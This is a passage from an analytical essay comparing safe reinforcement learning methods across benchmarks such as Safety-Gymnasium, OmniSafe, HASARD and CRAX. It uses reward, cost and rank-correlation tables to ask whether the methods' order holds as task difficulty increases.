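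Joshua Achiam co-wrote both papers, so a careless reimplementation is not an obvious explanation. But the tasks, robots and settings all changed between 2017 and 2019, and Safety Gym's version of CPO lacked the learned safety margin that most of the original experiments used.

Later results from Ji and colleagues allow a cleaner check because they ran the same implementation of CPO on both simple and complicated tasks. CPO kept to the limit on all six of their Velocity tasks, in which a robot only has to run below a set speed, but broke it on twelve of the twenty level 1 navigation tasks. This fits the idea that CPO's forecasts fail in more complicated surroundings.

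The other half of the reversal is less secure. TRPO-Lagrangian also broke the limit on twelve of those twenty tasks, so its clear advantage over CPO on safety had gone. (PPO-Lagrangian did better and broke it on six.)

A method's results seem to depend heavily on how it is coded. Ji and colleagues compared their own version of CPO with the one OpenAI released alongside Safety Gym. On the Goal task with the simplest robot, OpenAI's version had an average cost of 1.99 times the limit and theirs 1.10 times, with almost the same reward. On the Button task, in which the robot has to press the right button while avoiding hazards, the costs were 3.01 and 1.61 times the limit. If rewriting the code can cut the excess by more than half, CPO's fall in the rankings in 2019 is weak evidence about the effect of difficulty. It does show that a ranking from one set of simple tasks can fail to hold on another.

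### Eight methods in Safety-Gymnasium

Three safe methods are too few to say much about an order. The 2023 appendix of Ji and colleagues has eight: PPO-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian, PPOPID, CPO, FOCOPS, CUP (a relative of FOCOPS), RCPO (another Lagrangian method) and PCPO (a variant of CPO that projects an unsafe step back towards the safe region). The comparison below uses three robots, the two-wheeled Car and the four-legged Ant and Doggo. Each robot has four tasks (Goal, Push, Button and Circle) at levels 1 and 2, which gives twelve pairs of levels to compare.

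If the winner is the method with the highest reward among those within the limit, only two of the twelve pairs have the same winner at both levels. RCPO wins both levels of Ant's Push task, and PPO-Lagrangian wins both levels of Doggo's Circle task. Picking winners at random from the eight methods would produce 1.5 matches on average, so the level 1 winner is little help in choosing a method for level 2. Letting methods exceed the limit by 5% still leaves two matches.

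Someone who believes in a stable order can reply that the winner is a fragile measure. The scores come from ten evaluation runs, so a few bad episodes can push a good method over the limit and out of the contest. Comparing the whole order of rewards, whatever the cost, uses much more of the data. These are the values of Kendall's tau between levels 1 and 2 for the eight methods on two of the tasks:

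| Robot | Circle | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Car | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Doggo | 0.93 | −0.61 |

In the Circle task, the robot earns reward for circling and incurs a cost for crossing walls. Level 1 has two walls and level 2 has four. The methods' ranking by reward hardly changes between levels on any of the three robots. On Doggo, only one of the 28 pairs of methods switches order.

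The Goal task shows a very different pattern, probably because almost every safe method stops earning reward at level 2. On Doggo's level 2 Goal task, unconstrained PPO earns 42, while the best of the eight safe methods earns 0.28. The order of the safe methods is nearly the reverse of level 1. CPO drops from 12.73 to 0.03, which places it near the bottom, and CUP moves into first place by going from 0.16 to 0.28. Because the robots barely make progress towards the goal with any of these methods, CUP's higher rank is not good evidence that it copes better with dense hazards.

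The order of rewards holds where methods still earn a substantial reward at the harder level, but it does not hold where nearly all of them fail. This is a reasonable defence of the view, but it gives no prediction for the hard levels that researchers build because existing methods do badly on them.

The Circle results are weaker evidence for this view because the method that stayed within the cost limit changed between levels, even though the order of rewards was stable. On Car's Circle task, only PPO-Lagrangian is within the limit at level 1, with a cost of 20.6. At level 2 its cost is 29.9, and only CUP is within the limit. Both methods earned less reward than most of the others at both levels.

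Second, five of the eight safe methods earn far more reward on that task than PPO, which has no cost limit. At level 1, for example, RCPO earns 37.8 and PPO earns 21.9. A cost limit shouldn't raise the available reward, so something else must explain the gap, perhaps the training setup. That factor would presumably carry over from one level to the next and make the order look stable for reasons unrelated to safety.

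### Sixteen methods in OmniSafe

OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms*, an undated results page from a library of safe reinforcement learning code, covers sixteen safe methods on some of the same tasks. Each method trained for 10 million steps with a limit of 25. The methods rank in a moderately similar order by reward on levels 1 and 2 of the Goal task, with a tau of 0.49 for the simple Point robot and 0.57 for Car. Two random orderings of sixteen methods would reach 0.49 less than 1% of the time.

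Much of this agreement comes from the base learner, the reward-maximising algorithm to which a safety mechanism is added. Five of the safety mechanisms appear in two versions, one built on PPO and one on TRPO. On the Goal task with both robots, the TRPO version earns more reward in all ten comparisons at level 1 and in nine of ten at level 2. Safety Gym's averages showed the same pattern. The pattern is real and would have been visible at an easy level, but it concerns the choice of base learner and does not settle which safety mechanism to add.

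The top-ranked methods also change less in OmniSafe's results than in Safety-Gymnasium's appendix. OmniSafe has results for two robots on the Goal and Button tasks at two levels, which gives eight comparisons. Either PPOEarlyTerminated or TRPOEarlyTerminated ranks first in seven of them. At level 2, these two rank first and second on every task among the methods within the limit.

Early termination explains much of this, because it ends the episode once the agent reaches its cost limit. At level 2, seven of the pair's eight average costs are exactly 25.00 with no variation, as one would expect if the evaluation episodes also stopped at the limit. Such an agent can act recklessly and still pass, because the episode ends before it can incur more cost. Switching off a robot after its 25th unsafe step may be sensible in some settings, but it gives little evidence of whether the robot learned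 to avoid hazards.

Without this pair, the Goal task still has the same winner at both levels, which is TRPO with a PID multiplier on Point and RCPO on Car. On the Button task, the winner differs between levels on both robots. All the methods that stay within the limit on Car's Button task have negative rewards at both levels, so ranking first there means little.

Comparing the two tables shows roughly how much the order changes when the level stays the same. Eight methods appear in both tables, and on Car's Goal task the tau between their two reward rankings is 0.93 at level 1 and 0.79 at level 2. Between levels, the tau for the same methods is 0.50 in the results of Ji and colleagues and 0.64 in OmniSafe's. Changing the level therefore changed the order more than repeating the experiment did. However, several researchers worked on both libraries and many of the scores are nearly identical,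 so a fully independent repetition might agree less.

### HASARD's three levels

HASARD, the Doom benchmark, provides the best evidence for a stable order. It tests five safe reinforcement learning methods on six tasks at all three difficulty levels, with 500 million training steps per run. HASARD describes PPOPID as arguably the most effective method overall, because it stayed close to the safety limit in every setting and usually earned more reward than the other methods that did so.

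The level-by-level scores support that judgement. The cost limit is 50 on three tasks and 5 on the other three. Many of the average costs fall within a few per cent of the limit, so the table below lists the method with the highest reward among those that exceed the limit by no more than 5%.

| Task | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armament Burden: deliver weapons without overloading | PPOPID | PPOCost | PPOPID |
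| Volcanic Venture: collect items among lava | PPOPID | PPOPID | PPOPID |
| Remedy Rush: collect health items, avoid harmful ones | PPOPID | PPOPID | P3O |
| Collateral Damage: fire rockets at enemies, spare bystanders | PPOPID | P3O | PPOPID |
| Precipice Plunge: climb down a cave without hard falls | PPOCost | PPOPID | PPOPID |
| Detonator's Dilemma: blow up barrels, spare bystanders | PPOPID | PPOPID | PPOPID |

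PPOPID ranks first on five tasks at level 1, four at level 2 and five at level 3. Choosing PPOPID from the level 1 results alone would have been right for level 3 on every task except Remedy Rush, where P3O earned 14.3 and PPOPID 13.5.

The ranking is less consistent across levels when the cost limit is strict. Half of PPOPID's eighteen average costs are slightly over the limit, though none by more than 5%. Under HASARD's own rule, which allows no tolerance, PPOPID wins four tasks at level 1, two at level 2 and five at level 3. On Collateral Damage at level 2, for example, PPOPID and P3O are both disqualified with costs of 5.12. PPOSauté then wins with a cost of 3.21, even though it earns a reward of 6.4 and the other two earn about 27, so the strict rule seems to add noise here.

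The comparison between PPOPID and PPO-Lagrangian doesn't depend on the tolerance. PPOPID earns more reward on all six tasks at all three levels, and has a lower cost in sixteen of the eighteen cases. The two methods differ only in how they adjust the multiplier, and PPOPID's advantage persists through all the changes HASARD makes between levels, such as more lava, faster enemies and moving platforms.

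Failures also persist as difficulty increases. P3O exceeds the cost limit of 50 at every level of Precipice Plunge, with costs of 176, 179 and 429, and it exceeds the limit at every level of Detonator's Dilemma. In both tasks, its failure at the easiest level correctly predicts its failure at the harder ones.

But OmniSafe's results reverse these comparisons. PPO-Lagrangian gets more reward than its PID version in all eight combinations of task, robot and level. P3O, which is usually close behind PPOPID on HASARD, comes last or second to last in reward on the Goal task with both robots at both levels. The order of the base learners, TRPO and PPO, also reverses between the benchmarks. On HASARD, TRPO with a PID multiplier gets less reward than PPOPID on all six level 1 tasks, the only level with reported TRPO results.

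In each of these cases, moving to another benchmark changed the order of the methods more than moving to a harder level did. The two benchmarks differ in almost everything, including tasks, sensors, training length and method settings, so it is hard to say which difference changed the order. For someone choosing a method, an easy version of their own task is probably a better guide than the hardest level of another benchmark.

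PPOCost is the main exception to HASARD's stable order. On Armament Burden it earned rewards of 5.47 at level 1, 7.59 at level 2 and 0.04 at level 3. At level 2 it beat every other method, including unconstrained PPO, which earned 4.24. An overloaded agent moves slowly, so a penalty for overloading also helps it deliver weapons. At level 3, the agent's cost was only 0.05, which suggests that it had almost stopped picking things up. That level has decoys and acid pits, so a fixed penalty can easily make doing nothing the best choice.

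PPOCost fails in the opposite way on other tasks. In Detonator's Dilemma, its reward rose from 27.6 at level 1 to 50.0 at level 3, slightly above PPO's, while its cost rose from 8.5 to 19.8 against a limit of 5. The same penalty weight of 1 was too heavy for one task and too light for another, as expected of a fixed weight.

PPOCost accounts for most of the changes in ranking in the benchmark. Between levels 1 and 3, the five safe methods switch places in reward twelve times across the six tasks, and PPOCost is involved in nine of those switches. The average tau is 0.60 with PPOCost and 0.83 without it. Someone who holds that the order is stable could therefore limit the claim to methods that adapt their penalty to the cost they observe.

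Even the collapse on Armament Burden may be partly due to chance. HASARD also tests PPOCost with several penalty weights at level 1. With a weight of 1, the same as in the main experiments, it earned 0.13 on Armament Burden, compared with 5.47 in the main table. If PPOCost's reward can collapse at level 1 as well, part of the fall at level 3 could come from variation between training runs rather than from the harder level.

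## The view that the order of methods changes

The methods' mechanisms have different weaknesses, so a harder level will probably hurt some methods more than others, which could change their order. An easy level may also hide differences between methods. If a level has few hazards, almost any method learns to avoid them, so the scores are close and much of the order depends on chance.

Safety-Gymnasium's results suggested that the order of methods changes, since the winner differed between levels in ten of twelve comparisons. CRAX allows a closer look because Tomilin and colleagues report the reward and cost of every method on eight tasks at three levels. They found that no method dominates across tasks, but that could be true even if the order within each task stayed the same as it got harder. Testing for a change in order therefore requires comparing the levels within each task.

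### The experiment

Tomilin and colleagues trained seven safe methods and unconstrained PPO for 500 million steps per run, fifty times as many as in the runs on Safety Gym's simpler robots. Runs this long are practical because CRAX simulates about 300,000 steps per second on its Goal task, while Safety-Gymnasium simulates about 3,000 on the same machine. At those speeds, a run takes about half an hour instead of nearly two days.

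To check whether the new simulator behaves like the one it replaces, its developers trained PPO-Lagrangian on the same four-legged running task in both. In each simulator, the reward settled near 3,000 and the cost hovered around 25. The developers deliberately made several other inherited tasks harder, so scores on those tasks cannot be compared with older ones.

Four of the eight tasks are Reach, Velocity, Lift and Push, in which more hazards, a lower speed limit, fewer permitted feet and a moving goal raise the difficulty. The other four change like this:

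| Task | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal: a simple robot drives to goals | 12 pass-through hazards | 8 pass-through, 8 solid | 12 pass-through, 8 solid, in two shapes |
| Circle: the same robot circles a point | Boundaries on two sides | Tighter boundaries on four sides, 1 hazard | Tighter still, 2 hazards |
| Pathway: a two-legged walker steps around hazards | Gaps of up to 6 metres | Up to 4 metres | Up to 2 metres |
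| Height: a humanoid moves forward while crouching | Stay below 1.30 metres | 1.15 metres | 1.00 metre |

On Goal, the goals also shrink as the level rises. By default, each step touching a solid hazard adds 3 units of cost, while each step in a round pass-through hazard adds up to 2 at its centre and less towards its edge. Nine steps of contact with a solid hazard are enough to exceed the episode's cost limit.

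### How often each method is safe

This is the share of the eight tasks on which each method kept its cost under 25:

| Method | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPOPID | 100% | 50% | 88% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| PPOCost | 88% | 38% | 25% |
| CRPO | 75% | 62% | 38% |
| FOCOPS | 75% | 88% | 88% |
| P3O | 62% | 75% | 75% |
| PPOSauté | 38% | 25% | 12% |

PPOCost is tied for second place at level 1 but is second to last at level 3. CRPO also drops, while FOCOPS and P3O move up. PPOSauté is last throughout.

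A rank correlation puts a number on this. The correlations and counts of winners that follow are not Tomilin and colleagues' own, but come from applying the usual formulas to their published scores. Several methods have equal shares, so the right version of Kendall's tau is tau-b, which allows for ties:

tau-b = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / √(pairs not tied at level 1 × pairs not tied at level 3)

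Between levels 1 and 3, 13 of the 21 pairs of methods keep the same order and five reverse. Two pairs are tied at level 1 and one is tied at level 3. Tau-b is therefore (13 − 5) / √(19 × 20), or about 0.41. This is moderate agreement at best, and a random order would agree at least as well roughly one time in seven.

Three of the five disagreements involve PPOCost, and without it tau-b rises to 0.64. Someone who believes in a stable order could limit the claim to methods that adapt to the cost they observe, as with HASARD, and on this measure the narrower claim holds fairly well.

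PPOCost's decline partly fits the prediction that a fixed penalty fails as hazards increase. On Goal, its cost rises from 10.2 to 50.2 and then 87.5. But PPOCost is safe at every level of Pathway and Velocity, where rewards are in the thousands and its penalty weight of 1 should have little effect. On Velocity at level 1, it earns 3,156 less reward than PPO and avoids 1,152 units of cost, so PPO does better if reward and cost are weighted equally. The penalty may have been heavier in practice, because CRAX multiplies rewards by 0.1 during training. If it doesn't scale costs too, a weight of 1 acts like a weight of 10.

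All four of PPOPID's failures at level 2 exceed the cost limit by 1.5 units or less, so its dip there is less serious than it looks. This fits the earlier suspicion that its large proportional gain would let the cost settle slightly above the limit.

### Which method wins each task

These methods earn the most reward within the limit on each task:

| Task | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
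| Goal | PPO-Lagrangian, 34.3 | FOCOPS, 73.3 | P3O, 56.0 |
| Reach | PPOSauté, 176.6 | CRPO, 186.9 | FOCOPS, 125.4 |
| Pathway | P3O, 9,137 | P3O, 7,461 | PPOCost, 4,303 |
| Velocity | PPO-Lagrangian, 2,443 | P3O, 1,786 | PPOPID, 903 |
| Lift | P3O, 16.6 | P3O, 13.6 | P3O, 0.1 |
| Push | FOCOPS, 64.3 | FOCOPS, 40.5 | FOCOPS, 40.8 |
| Circle | CRPO, 114.5 | CRPO, 88.4 | FOCOPS, 57.7 |
| Height | PPOSauté, 4,848 | P3O, 2,311 | P3O, 2,753 |

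The level 1 winner also wins at level 3 on two of the eight tasks, Push and Lift. Picking both winners at random from seven methods would give 1.1 matches on average, and two or more about a third of the time. So the winner at the easiest level is almost no help in choosing a method for the hardest one. (Allowing costs up to 5% over the limit adds Circle and makes it three.)

The safest method is rarely the one that wins. PPO-Lagrangian keeps to the limit on every task at levels 2 and 3 but wins none of them. P3O wins the most tasks at level 2 and ties for the most at levels 1 and 3, but it breaks the limit on two or three tasks at each of these levels. Judged only by number of wins, P3O could count as a stable leader, although the tasks it wins change with the level. Of the two tasks it wins at level 1, it keeps only Lift.

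Push is the only task where one safe method convincingly stays the best as difficulty increases. At level 1, FOCOPS nearly matches PPO's reward (64.3 against 64.5) while staying within the cost limit. At level 3, it earns 82% of PPO's reward, while the next best safe method, PPOPID, earns a reward of only 5.9. A lead that large is unlikely to come from the choice of seeds or a one-unit difference in cost.

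### What happens on Goal

Goal is the closest relative of the task in Safety Gym, and it has the most dramatic change of order. The cost is in brackets:

| Method | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no limit | 36.6 (100.4) | 30.0 (97.3) | 25.7 (192.7) |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 34.3 (24.9) | 16.7 (7.3) | 7.0 (18.8) |
| PPOPID | 34.0 (24.9) | 25.6 (25.3) | 8.6 (26.0) |
| CRPO | 33.2 (24.8) | 18.9 (26.1) | 12.1 (25.9) |
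| PPOCost | 27.1 (10.2) | 23.5 (50.2) | 14.8 (87.5) |
| P3O | 33.6 (25.2) | 64.1 (23.4) | 56.0 (23.5) |
| FOCOPS | 37.2 (25.1) | 73.3 (24.6) | 63.6 (26.6) |
| PPOSauté | 33.9 (94.0) | 61.3 (126.9) | 52.7 (191.0) |

PPO-Lagrangian ranks first at level 1, with a reward of 34.3, but its reward at level 3 is 7.0, the lowest of any method. PPO's reward falls by much less, so PPO-Lagrangian's reward as a fraction of PPO's drops from 0.94 to 0.27.

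Its cost of 7.3 at level 2, far below the limit of 25, suggests why. The agent is giving up reward to avoid hazards it could enter without exceeding the limit, as it would if the multiplier overshot. PPOPID, which damps the multiplier, has a cost of 25.3 on the same level and earns half again as much reward. At level 3 the damping hardly helps, and both methods earn less than 10.

At level 1, every safe method except PPOCost earns between 33 and 37, and PPO-Lagrangian beats PPOPID by 0.3. These scores are so close that it's a stretch to say hazards overturned the order. Level 1 is easy enough that six quite different methods do about equally well, and the differences only appear at higher levels. Either way, the level 1 results are a poor guide for choosing a method. But the distinction matters for explaining why the rankings change, because when scores at easy levels are nearly tied, a large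 change in rank doesn't require any method to have been clearly better at first.

At the harder levels, P3O, FOCOPS and PPOSauté score roughly twice as high as PPO and nearly twice as high as they did at level 1. This is strange, because the goals are smaller and there are more hazards, and PPO and the other four safe methods all score lower than they did at level 1. As on Safety-Gymnasium's Circle task, the cost limit can't explain why safe methods beat PPO.

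The pattern looks more like a difference in set-up, perhaps in the scale of the reward, than the result of PPO training badly, though the scores alone can't confirm that. PPOSauté's cost at level 3 is almost the same as PPO's (191.0 against 192.7), which suggests that the two robots drive in a similar way. If they do, one should not earn twice the reward of the other. On Push and Circle, which use the same robot, none of the three methods beats PPO by more than about 1%.

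If the scale is the problem, halving the three methods' rewards roughly corrects for it. P3O would then earn 28.0 at level 3, still four times as much as PPO-Lagrangian, and would still rank first. However, its retained reward of 2.2 is not usable. A different error could also change which method ranks first.

### Tasks on which first place means little

In Lift, P3O ranks first at both level 1 and level 3, but its lead at level 3 has no practical meaning. At level 1, it earns 16.6, almost as much as PPO, and keeps well within the cost limit. At level 3, the six-legged spider has to walk on its two middle feet, and no method learned to do this safely. Every method that keeps to the limit earns 0.1 or less, and P3O ranks first among them only because its reward rounds to 0.1 while the others' round to 0.0. PPOCost and PPOSauté earn 17.5 and 17.0, slightly more than PPO, but their costs are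 above 100.

This is a floor effect, in which scores pile up at the bottom of the scale and can't separate good methods from bad ones. The case is therefore not evidence that the order held or changed. That leaves only one case in which the level 1 winner kept its place.

Floor effects also distort the shares of safe tasks, because a robot that achieves nothing usually incurs little cost. On Pathway, FOCOPS earns about a tenth of PPO's reward at level 1 and less than that at higher levels, while its cost stays between 6 and 7. Falling over has a default cost of 5 and ends the episode, so these robots are counted as safe even though they probably take only a few steps before they fall.

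At level 3, FOCOPS is within the limit on seven tasks, but on four of them (Pathway, Velocity, Lift and Height) it earns less than a tenth of PPO's reward. On the other three (Reach, Push and Circle), it is both safe and the best method available. Its weakness on robots with many joints fits the prediction that poor reward estimates would distort its target policy. But it is already weak on those tasks at level 1, so more difficulty changes its rank there very little.

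CRPO has the same problem on Pathway, where its reward falls from 1,147 to 628. If a task counted as safe only when the method also earned at least a tenth of PPO's reward, FOCOPS would have three safe tasks at level 3 instead of seven, CRPO would have one instead of three, and PPO-Lagrangian would still have six.

Two tasks have the opposite problem at level 1, where the cost limit of 25 is too loose to bind. Even unconstrained PPO stays under it, with a cost of 15.0 on Pathway and 20.2 on Height, so every safe method passes. This is how PPOSauté, by far the least safe method overall, wins Height. At level 3, PPO's costs rise to 36.7 and 53.8, and the limit does bind. Comparing the winners at these two levels therefore compares walking performance alone with walking performance under a safety constraint.

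Leaving out both tasks barely changes the overall results. Over the other six, tau-b for the safe shares is 0.39 instead of 0.41, and the winner stays the same on two, one of which is Lift. The non-binding limits therefore don't explain the disagreement between levels, although they make the results on the two omitted tasks hard to interpret.

### Why CRAX and HASARD disagree

PPOPID leads on HASARD at all three levels, but on CRAX it wins nothing at levels 1 and 2 and only Velocity at level 3, where four methods finish within 7% of one another. Allowing costs up to 5% over the limit does not give it any more wins.

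PPOPID's advantage over PPO-Lagrangian also disappears on CRAX. On HASARD, PPOPID earned more reward in all eighteen comparisons. On CRAX, it earns more in eleven of twenty-four, less in twelve, and the same in one. It is ahead on two tasks at level 1, four at level 2 and five at level 3. This trend is consistent with a damped multiplier helping more when early costs are larger, but several of the gaps are tiny.

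CRAX includes all five of HASARD's safe methods, so the two benchmarks can be compared more directly. Ranking those five by reward alone gives ten pairs per task. Between levels 1 and 3, 12 of 60 pairs switch places on HASARD and 36 of 80 on CRAX. The average tau is 0.60 on HASARD and 0.08 on CRAX.

Excluding PPOCost raises CRAX's average only to 0.10, whereas it raised HASARD's to 0.83. On Goal, the order of the other four methods is PPO-Lagrangian, PPOPID, PPOSauté, P3O at level 1 and exactly the reverse at level 3. The exact reversal is partly luck, since the level 1 gaps were below 1. The claim that the order holds for methods with an adaptive penalty therefore fits CRAX's safety shares reasonably well, but not its rewards.

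The stability of the order may depend on the benchmark. HASARD's agent plays variations of the same game using camera images, while CRAX uses a rolling robot, a robot arm and three kinds of walker. This variety can't explain a change of order within one task, though, because the robot is the same at every level. Something else must differ between the levels, and in CRAX that may include how the experiments were run.

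### A possible break between level 1 and the harder levels

The current version of Tomilin and colleagues' CRAX paper has the same scores for levels 2 and 3 as an earlier version, apart from a few small changes and the addition of CRPO, but most of its level 1 scores are new. The team seems to have rerun most methods at level 1 and kept the older results for the harder levels.

That may matter, because something else apparently changed between the two versions. On Reach at level 1, PPO's reward is almost identical in both (206.7 and 205.9), but its cost doubled from 41.5 to 84.8. PPO ignores cost, so the more likely explanation is a change in the hazards or in how the benchmark counts them. In the current table, PPO has a higher cost with four hazards than with seven.

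PPOCost changed even more. It was safe on four of the eight level 1 tasks in the earlier version and is safe on seven in the current one. On Lift, for example, its cost was 45.9 and is now 23.0. Its safe share falls from 88% to 25%, the largest drop in the table, but would fall from 50% to 25% with the earlier level 1 result. Replacing the 88% with 50% in the current table raises tau-b from 0.41 to 0.75.

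The correlations between neighbouring levels also point to a break:

| Levels compared | Tau-b for safe shares | Average tau for rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.15 | 0.39 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.41 | 0.36 |

The rankings at levels 2 and 3 are fairly similar, but the ranking at level 1 differs from both. On Reach, all seven methods rank in the same order by reward at levels 2 and 3.

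Level 1 may differ because easy levels really are different, with few hazards and scores that bunch together, as on Goal, or because Tomilin and colleagues ran it later and with other settings, or both. The later run and other settings would make CRAX much weaker evidence for a changing order, and the published scores don't show how much of the change they account for.

Using the earlier level 1 scores changes the count of winners less than it changes the shares. The level 1 winner also wins at level 3 on two of eight tasks with either version, but the tasks are Push and Velocity with the earlier scores and Push and Lift with the current ones. PPOSauté's level 1 scores are the same in both versions, and if they are out of date, its level 1 win on Reach may be wrong. Without PPOSauté, FOCOPS wins Reach at both levels. That raises the count to three of eight, which still makes level 1 a poor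 guide to the winner at level 3.

### P3O overtakes PPO-Lagrangian

The clearest change of order on CRAX is between P3O and PPO-Lagrangian, which both adapt their penalty. P3O earns more reward than PPO-Lagrangian on four of the eight tasks at level 1, seven at level 2 and all eight at level 3. With the earlier level 1 scores, P3O earns more on three tasks at that level instead of four, so the trend holds with either version.

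The update rules also predict this change, since larger early violations should make PPO-Lagrangian's multiplier overshoot further, while P3O's penalty stops at the limit.

Three of P3O's eight leads at level 3 are too small to matter much: 2,098 against 2,076 on Pathway, 856 against 844 on Velocity, and 0.1 against 0.0 on Lift. The other five are larger. For example, P3O earns 13.9 against 5.8 on Push and 2,753 against 1,984 on Height, and it would still lead on Goal if its suspicious score there were halved.

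OmniSafe's results do not show the same reversal, since P3O ranks near the bottom on the Goal task at both levels. OmniSafe's runs were one-fiftieth as long as CRAX's, so the reversal may appear only after long training, or it may depend on how CRAX sets P3O's penalty.

P3O's extra reward comes with more violations. At level 3, its cost is 25.6 on Push and 27.5 on Circle, both over the limit, while PPO-Lagrangian is safe on every task. PPO-Lagrangian is also safe on more tasks than P3O at level 1. So for this pair, the order by safety is the same at all three levels, and only the order by reward changes.

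## The view that present experiments cannot settle the order

A sceptic accepts that the order of methods may change with difficulty, but doubts that existing scores can show whether it does. Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that a reliable ranking of reinforcement learning algorithms usually takes more computing time than researchers have, and that published rankings should count only as examples of what can happen. They studied ordinary reinforcement learning, without a cost limit. Safe reinforcement learning has the same problems and an extra one, because a ranking also depends on which methods stay within the limit.

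Random variation can make a stable order look unstable. Suppose the true order never changes, but the experiment at each level puts a pair of methods in the right order only 80% of the time. Two levels then agree on a pair when both are right (64%) or both are wrong (4%), so the expected tau is 0.68 − 0.32 = 0.36. The average tau between the reward rankings at levels 1 and 3 of CRAX is also 0.36, so that figure alone is not enough to conclude that difficulty changed the true order.

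The other CRAX correlations weaken this explanation but don't rule it out. Levels 2 and 3 agree much better, with a tau of 0.66. If the true order were the same at every level, the experiments at levels 2 and 3 would have to order pairs of methods correctly about 91% of the time, compared with only about 72% at level 1. Level 1 could be that much less reliable, because the scores on some of its tasks are nearly tied.

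### Variation between training runs

Tomilin and colleagues measured the variation by training every method with 20 seeds on all eight level 1 tasks. They then calculated how wide the 95% confidence interval would have been with fewer seeds. It would have extended about 90% of the mean to either side with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. With three seeds, the interval around a mean reward of 50 would run from about 30 to 70.

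CRAX's main results use ten seeds, which give an interval of about 5% on Goal and Circle but still about 30% on Push, Lift and Pathway. More seeds hardly help on the hardest tasks, because an agent occasionally fails to learn anything useful. Small samples can also look more precise than they are. On Reach and Push, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to have similar results.

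Many of CRAX's winners lead by less than this variation. On Goal, Pathway and Velocity, the level 1 winner leads the next safe method by about 1% or less. On Lift the lead is 7%, but the interval is about 30%. So for half of the eight tasks, it isn't clear which method won at level 1, and it makes little sense to ask whether the winner kept its place at level 3. Nobody has measured the variation at levels 2 and 3, where failed runs are presumably more common.

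Jordan and colleagues' experiment suggests that far more seeds may be necessary. They ran each of eight algorithms about 334,000 times on each of fourteen small classic tasks and treated the results as the truth. They drew small samples from these results, as if each were one team's experiment, and checked how often the confidence intervals missed the true value. They concluded that such intervals are not trustworthy with fewer than 100 seeds per algorithm and task. Finding the best algorithm could take 1,000 seeds or more if the tasks are weighted so that no algorithm can win just because of the weights chosen.

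The figure of 1,000 seeds applies to close comparisons under a demanding weighting. Far fewer seeds are enough when one algorithm dominates on every task or when the gap is very large, as with FOCOPS's lead at level 3 of Push.

### The choice of tasks

A ranking can also depend on which tasks a benchmark includes. Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, tested this for offline learning, in which an agent learns from recorded data without acting during training. They trained ten algorithms on 114 datasets, then drew thousands of random subsets from the 57 that involve continuous control, such as moving a robot's joints. The best algorithm on a subset differed from the best on the full set 24.7% of the time with 10 datasets, 20.8% with 15, and about 10% with 25.

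Any of three algorithms could rank first, depending on which 10 or 12 datasets were chosen. CRAX has eight tasks and HASARD six, so the method that ranks best overall on either benchmark could easily change with a different choice of tasks.

Comparing difficulty levels within the same task avoids part of this problem, but CRAX's eight tasks are still a small sample. The method that won at level 1 also won at level 3 on two of them. If the eight were a random draw from all the tasks someone might care about, the true share of tasks with the same winner at both levels could be anywhere from 3% to 65%.

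### Settings

More seeds don't help if the settings are poor. Omi and colleagues found that scores varied more between settings than between seeds in 92% of the combinations of algorithm and dataset that they checked. They also found that on continuous control, most of the gain in score from searching for better settings came within 25 to 50 trials, but the ranking of algorithms kept shifting after that.

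CRAX has a striking example. Its PPO-based methods use a clip of 0.3, which means that PPO stops rewarding a change in an action's probability beyond 30% in one update. Tomilin and colleagues took this and most other shared settings from software tuned for robots that run without a safety limit. They then varied one setting at a time on three level 1 tasks, with three seeds and 300 million training steps. These are the rewards on Push:

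| Setting changed | PPO-Lagrangian | PPOPID | P3O | FOCOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3 | 31.4 | 34.0 | 50.3 |
| Clip lowered to 0.2 | 74.7 | 75.3 | 66.7 | Not used |
| Clip lowered to 0.1 | 81.2 | 81.4 | 82.1 | Not used |
| Learning rate doubled | 51.4 | 58.4 | 60.2 | 47.7 |
| Bonus for random actions removed | 4.7 | 4.0 | 9.8 | 53.5 |
| Bonus for random actions quadrupled | 70.1 | 69.7 | 74.5 | 29.3 |

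FOCOPS has a clear lead with the original settings but comes last when the clip is 0.1. The safety mechanisms are the same in both cases, and the costs stay within about one unit of the limit. FOCOPS doesn't use a clip, so the unsuitable value in the original comparison affected only the other three methods. Changing the bonus for random actions, which encourages exploration, also reverses the order. FOCOPS earns over eleven times as much reward as PPO-Lagrangian with no bonus, but less than half as much with a large one.

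In separate runs of 500 million steps, loosening the term that keeps FOCOPS's new policy close to the old one also raised its reward on Push, from 52.8 to 71.2. The other three methods still earned more with a clip of 0.1 and less training. With that clip, at least one of them also scored slightly higher than FOCOPS on Goal (37.4 against 36.8) and Reach (116.4 against 112.9).

This undermines the best example of a stable winner in CRAX, because Push was the only task where a safe method kept a convincing lead at every level. Unlike random variation, a poor setting can make the order look stable for reasons unrelated to safety, because it can hold a method back at every level if researchers use it throughout. Tomilin and colleagues ran these tests only at level 1, so it's unknown whether a lower clip would also overturn FOCOPS's lead at level 3.

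P3O's advantage over PPO-Lagrangian, the clearest change of order in CRAX, is also less certain than it looked. On Push, P3O earns 34% more reward than PPO-Lagrangian with the original clip but only 1% more with a clip of 0.1. Its advantage at level 3 might also shrink with a clip of 0.1.

Settings affect cost much less than they affect reward. The costs of PPO-Lagrangian, PPOPID and FOCOPS stayed within about 1.5 units of the limit on Goal and Push in all but one configuration. P3O was less reliable, and its cost on Reach ranged from about 22 to 50. The sceptic's argument about settings is therefore strong against rankings by reward but weaker against claims about which methods are safe.

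### The same experiment with different results

CRAX contains something close to a repeat of its own main experiment. The runs that tested safety settings include each method's original configuration, with the same task, level and number of training steps as in the main results. The stated difference is that they used three seeds instead of ten. The rewards are nearly identical on Goal, where every method is within 3% of its main score, but not on the other two tasks:

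| Method | Push, 3 seeds | Push, 10 seeds | Reach, 3 seeds | Reach, 10 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOCOPS | 52.8 | 64.3 | 120.7 | 149.4 |
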